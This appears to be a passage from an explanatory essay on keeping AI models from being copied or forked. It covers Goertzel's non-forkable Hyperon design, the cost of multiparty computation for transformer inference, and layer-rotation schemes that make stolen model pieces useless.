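The network would also be easiest to fork when it was new. Until the network has built up a large protected record of successful reasoning, the controller contains little that an attacker couldn't learn independently. This is a serious weakness for a near-complete AGI, because a group that forked Hyperon just before it became powerful would have the same code as everyone else and could start building its own controller.

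Finally, the design does not by itself stop authorised users from misusing the network. In Goertzel's words, "non-forkability is not non-abusability". A group with enough authorised computers could ask for help with something harmful, so the network would still need rules on which tasks to refuse and people able to enforce them.

No one has yet shown the design working at large scale. Goertzel has published a first draft of the mathematics and says there is a lot more to do. Developers were still preparing ASI:Chain for launch when he wrote. The most useful test would compare the full network with a well-funded fork that had all the public code but not the protected controller. If the fork did nearly as well on hard tasks, the controller would not be worth protecting in this way.

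### Could it work for a large neural network?

The most direct approach would be to split all of a model's weights into secret shares and run the whole model by multiparty computation, but this is far too slow. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that use cryptography to hide a model's weights, its users' inputs or both. The largest model that anyone had run under conventional protection had 13 billion parameters, while the largest models in commercial use have more than a trillion. The paper projects that a model with 70 billion parameters would take minutes to hours per token.

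Multiparty computation is impractical even for a small model. According to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), it takes about five minutes per token on a model with 7 billion parameters, so a 1,000-token answer would take about three and a half days. Part of the delay comes from messages between the parties, but the calculations are also slow. In *Federated Inference* (2026), small networks ran roughly 50 to 200 times slower with secret-sharing arithmetic, even on a single laptop with no messages to send.

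The security may also be weaker than an open network needs. Das and colleagues note that most of these systems assume participants follow the rules but may try to learn secrets from what they see. Protecting against participants who break the rules adds considerable overhead.

A small controller is more realistic. *FuseFSS* (2026) ran BERT-large, a 2018 language model with about 340 million parameters, across two servers in 3 seconds on a 128-token input. Each run used up 37 gigabytes of key material prepared in advance. At one run per decision, a thousand decisions would take 50 minutes and 37 terabytes of keys. That might be acceptable for a few important choices between data centres, but not for constant use by volunteers' home computers.

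The main difficulty is that the knowledge and reasoning of today's large language models are spread through their weights, so no small part contains most of a model's ability. Developers could use multiparty computation to protect the software that decides when to call the model or use a tool, but a thief who had the weights could write their own version of that software. For Goertzel's idea to work, developers would have to build a model that was much less useful without its protected part, and make that part hard to retrain.

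A different method keeps a neural network split up with much less overhead. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that many participants train and run together, each holding only some of its layers. An attacker might leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected every layer. To prevent this, the system keeps changing the layers so that layers collected at different times don't work together.

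A toy version has two layers. The first multiplies a number by 6 and the second by 5, so the model multiplies by 30. The system doubles the first layer to 12 and halves the second to 2.5, which still gives 30. Later it triples the first to 36 and divides the second by 3, to about 0.83, which again gives 30. An attacker who copied the first layer when it was 12 and the second when it was 0.83 would have a model that multiplies by 10. The real system does this with large random matrices and their inverses.

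Long and colleagues tested the method on models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text as well as before. Changing the layers every 30 seconds made the model about 3% slower and used 10% more memory. Repairing a mismatched set of layers by further training took at least 60% as many tokens as training from scratch. If that held for the $700 million run, the stolen pieces would save an attacker at most $280 million.

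The method assumes that no attacker controls enough computers to hold all the layers at once. A laboratory that trains on its own cluster holds them all there, so a thief who broke in could copy the complete set at once. The laboratory might divide the layers between separately guarded sites, but it would also have to protect its checkpoints, since a thief would need only one saved copy of the whole model. A rival could also still use distillation, training its own model on the original's outputs.

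Long and colleagues designed their system so that the code and data can stay public. The system protects what the participants spent on training, but a rival needs only the chips to train its own model from the same code.
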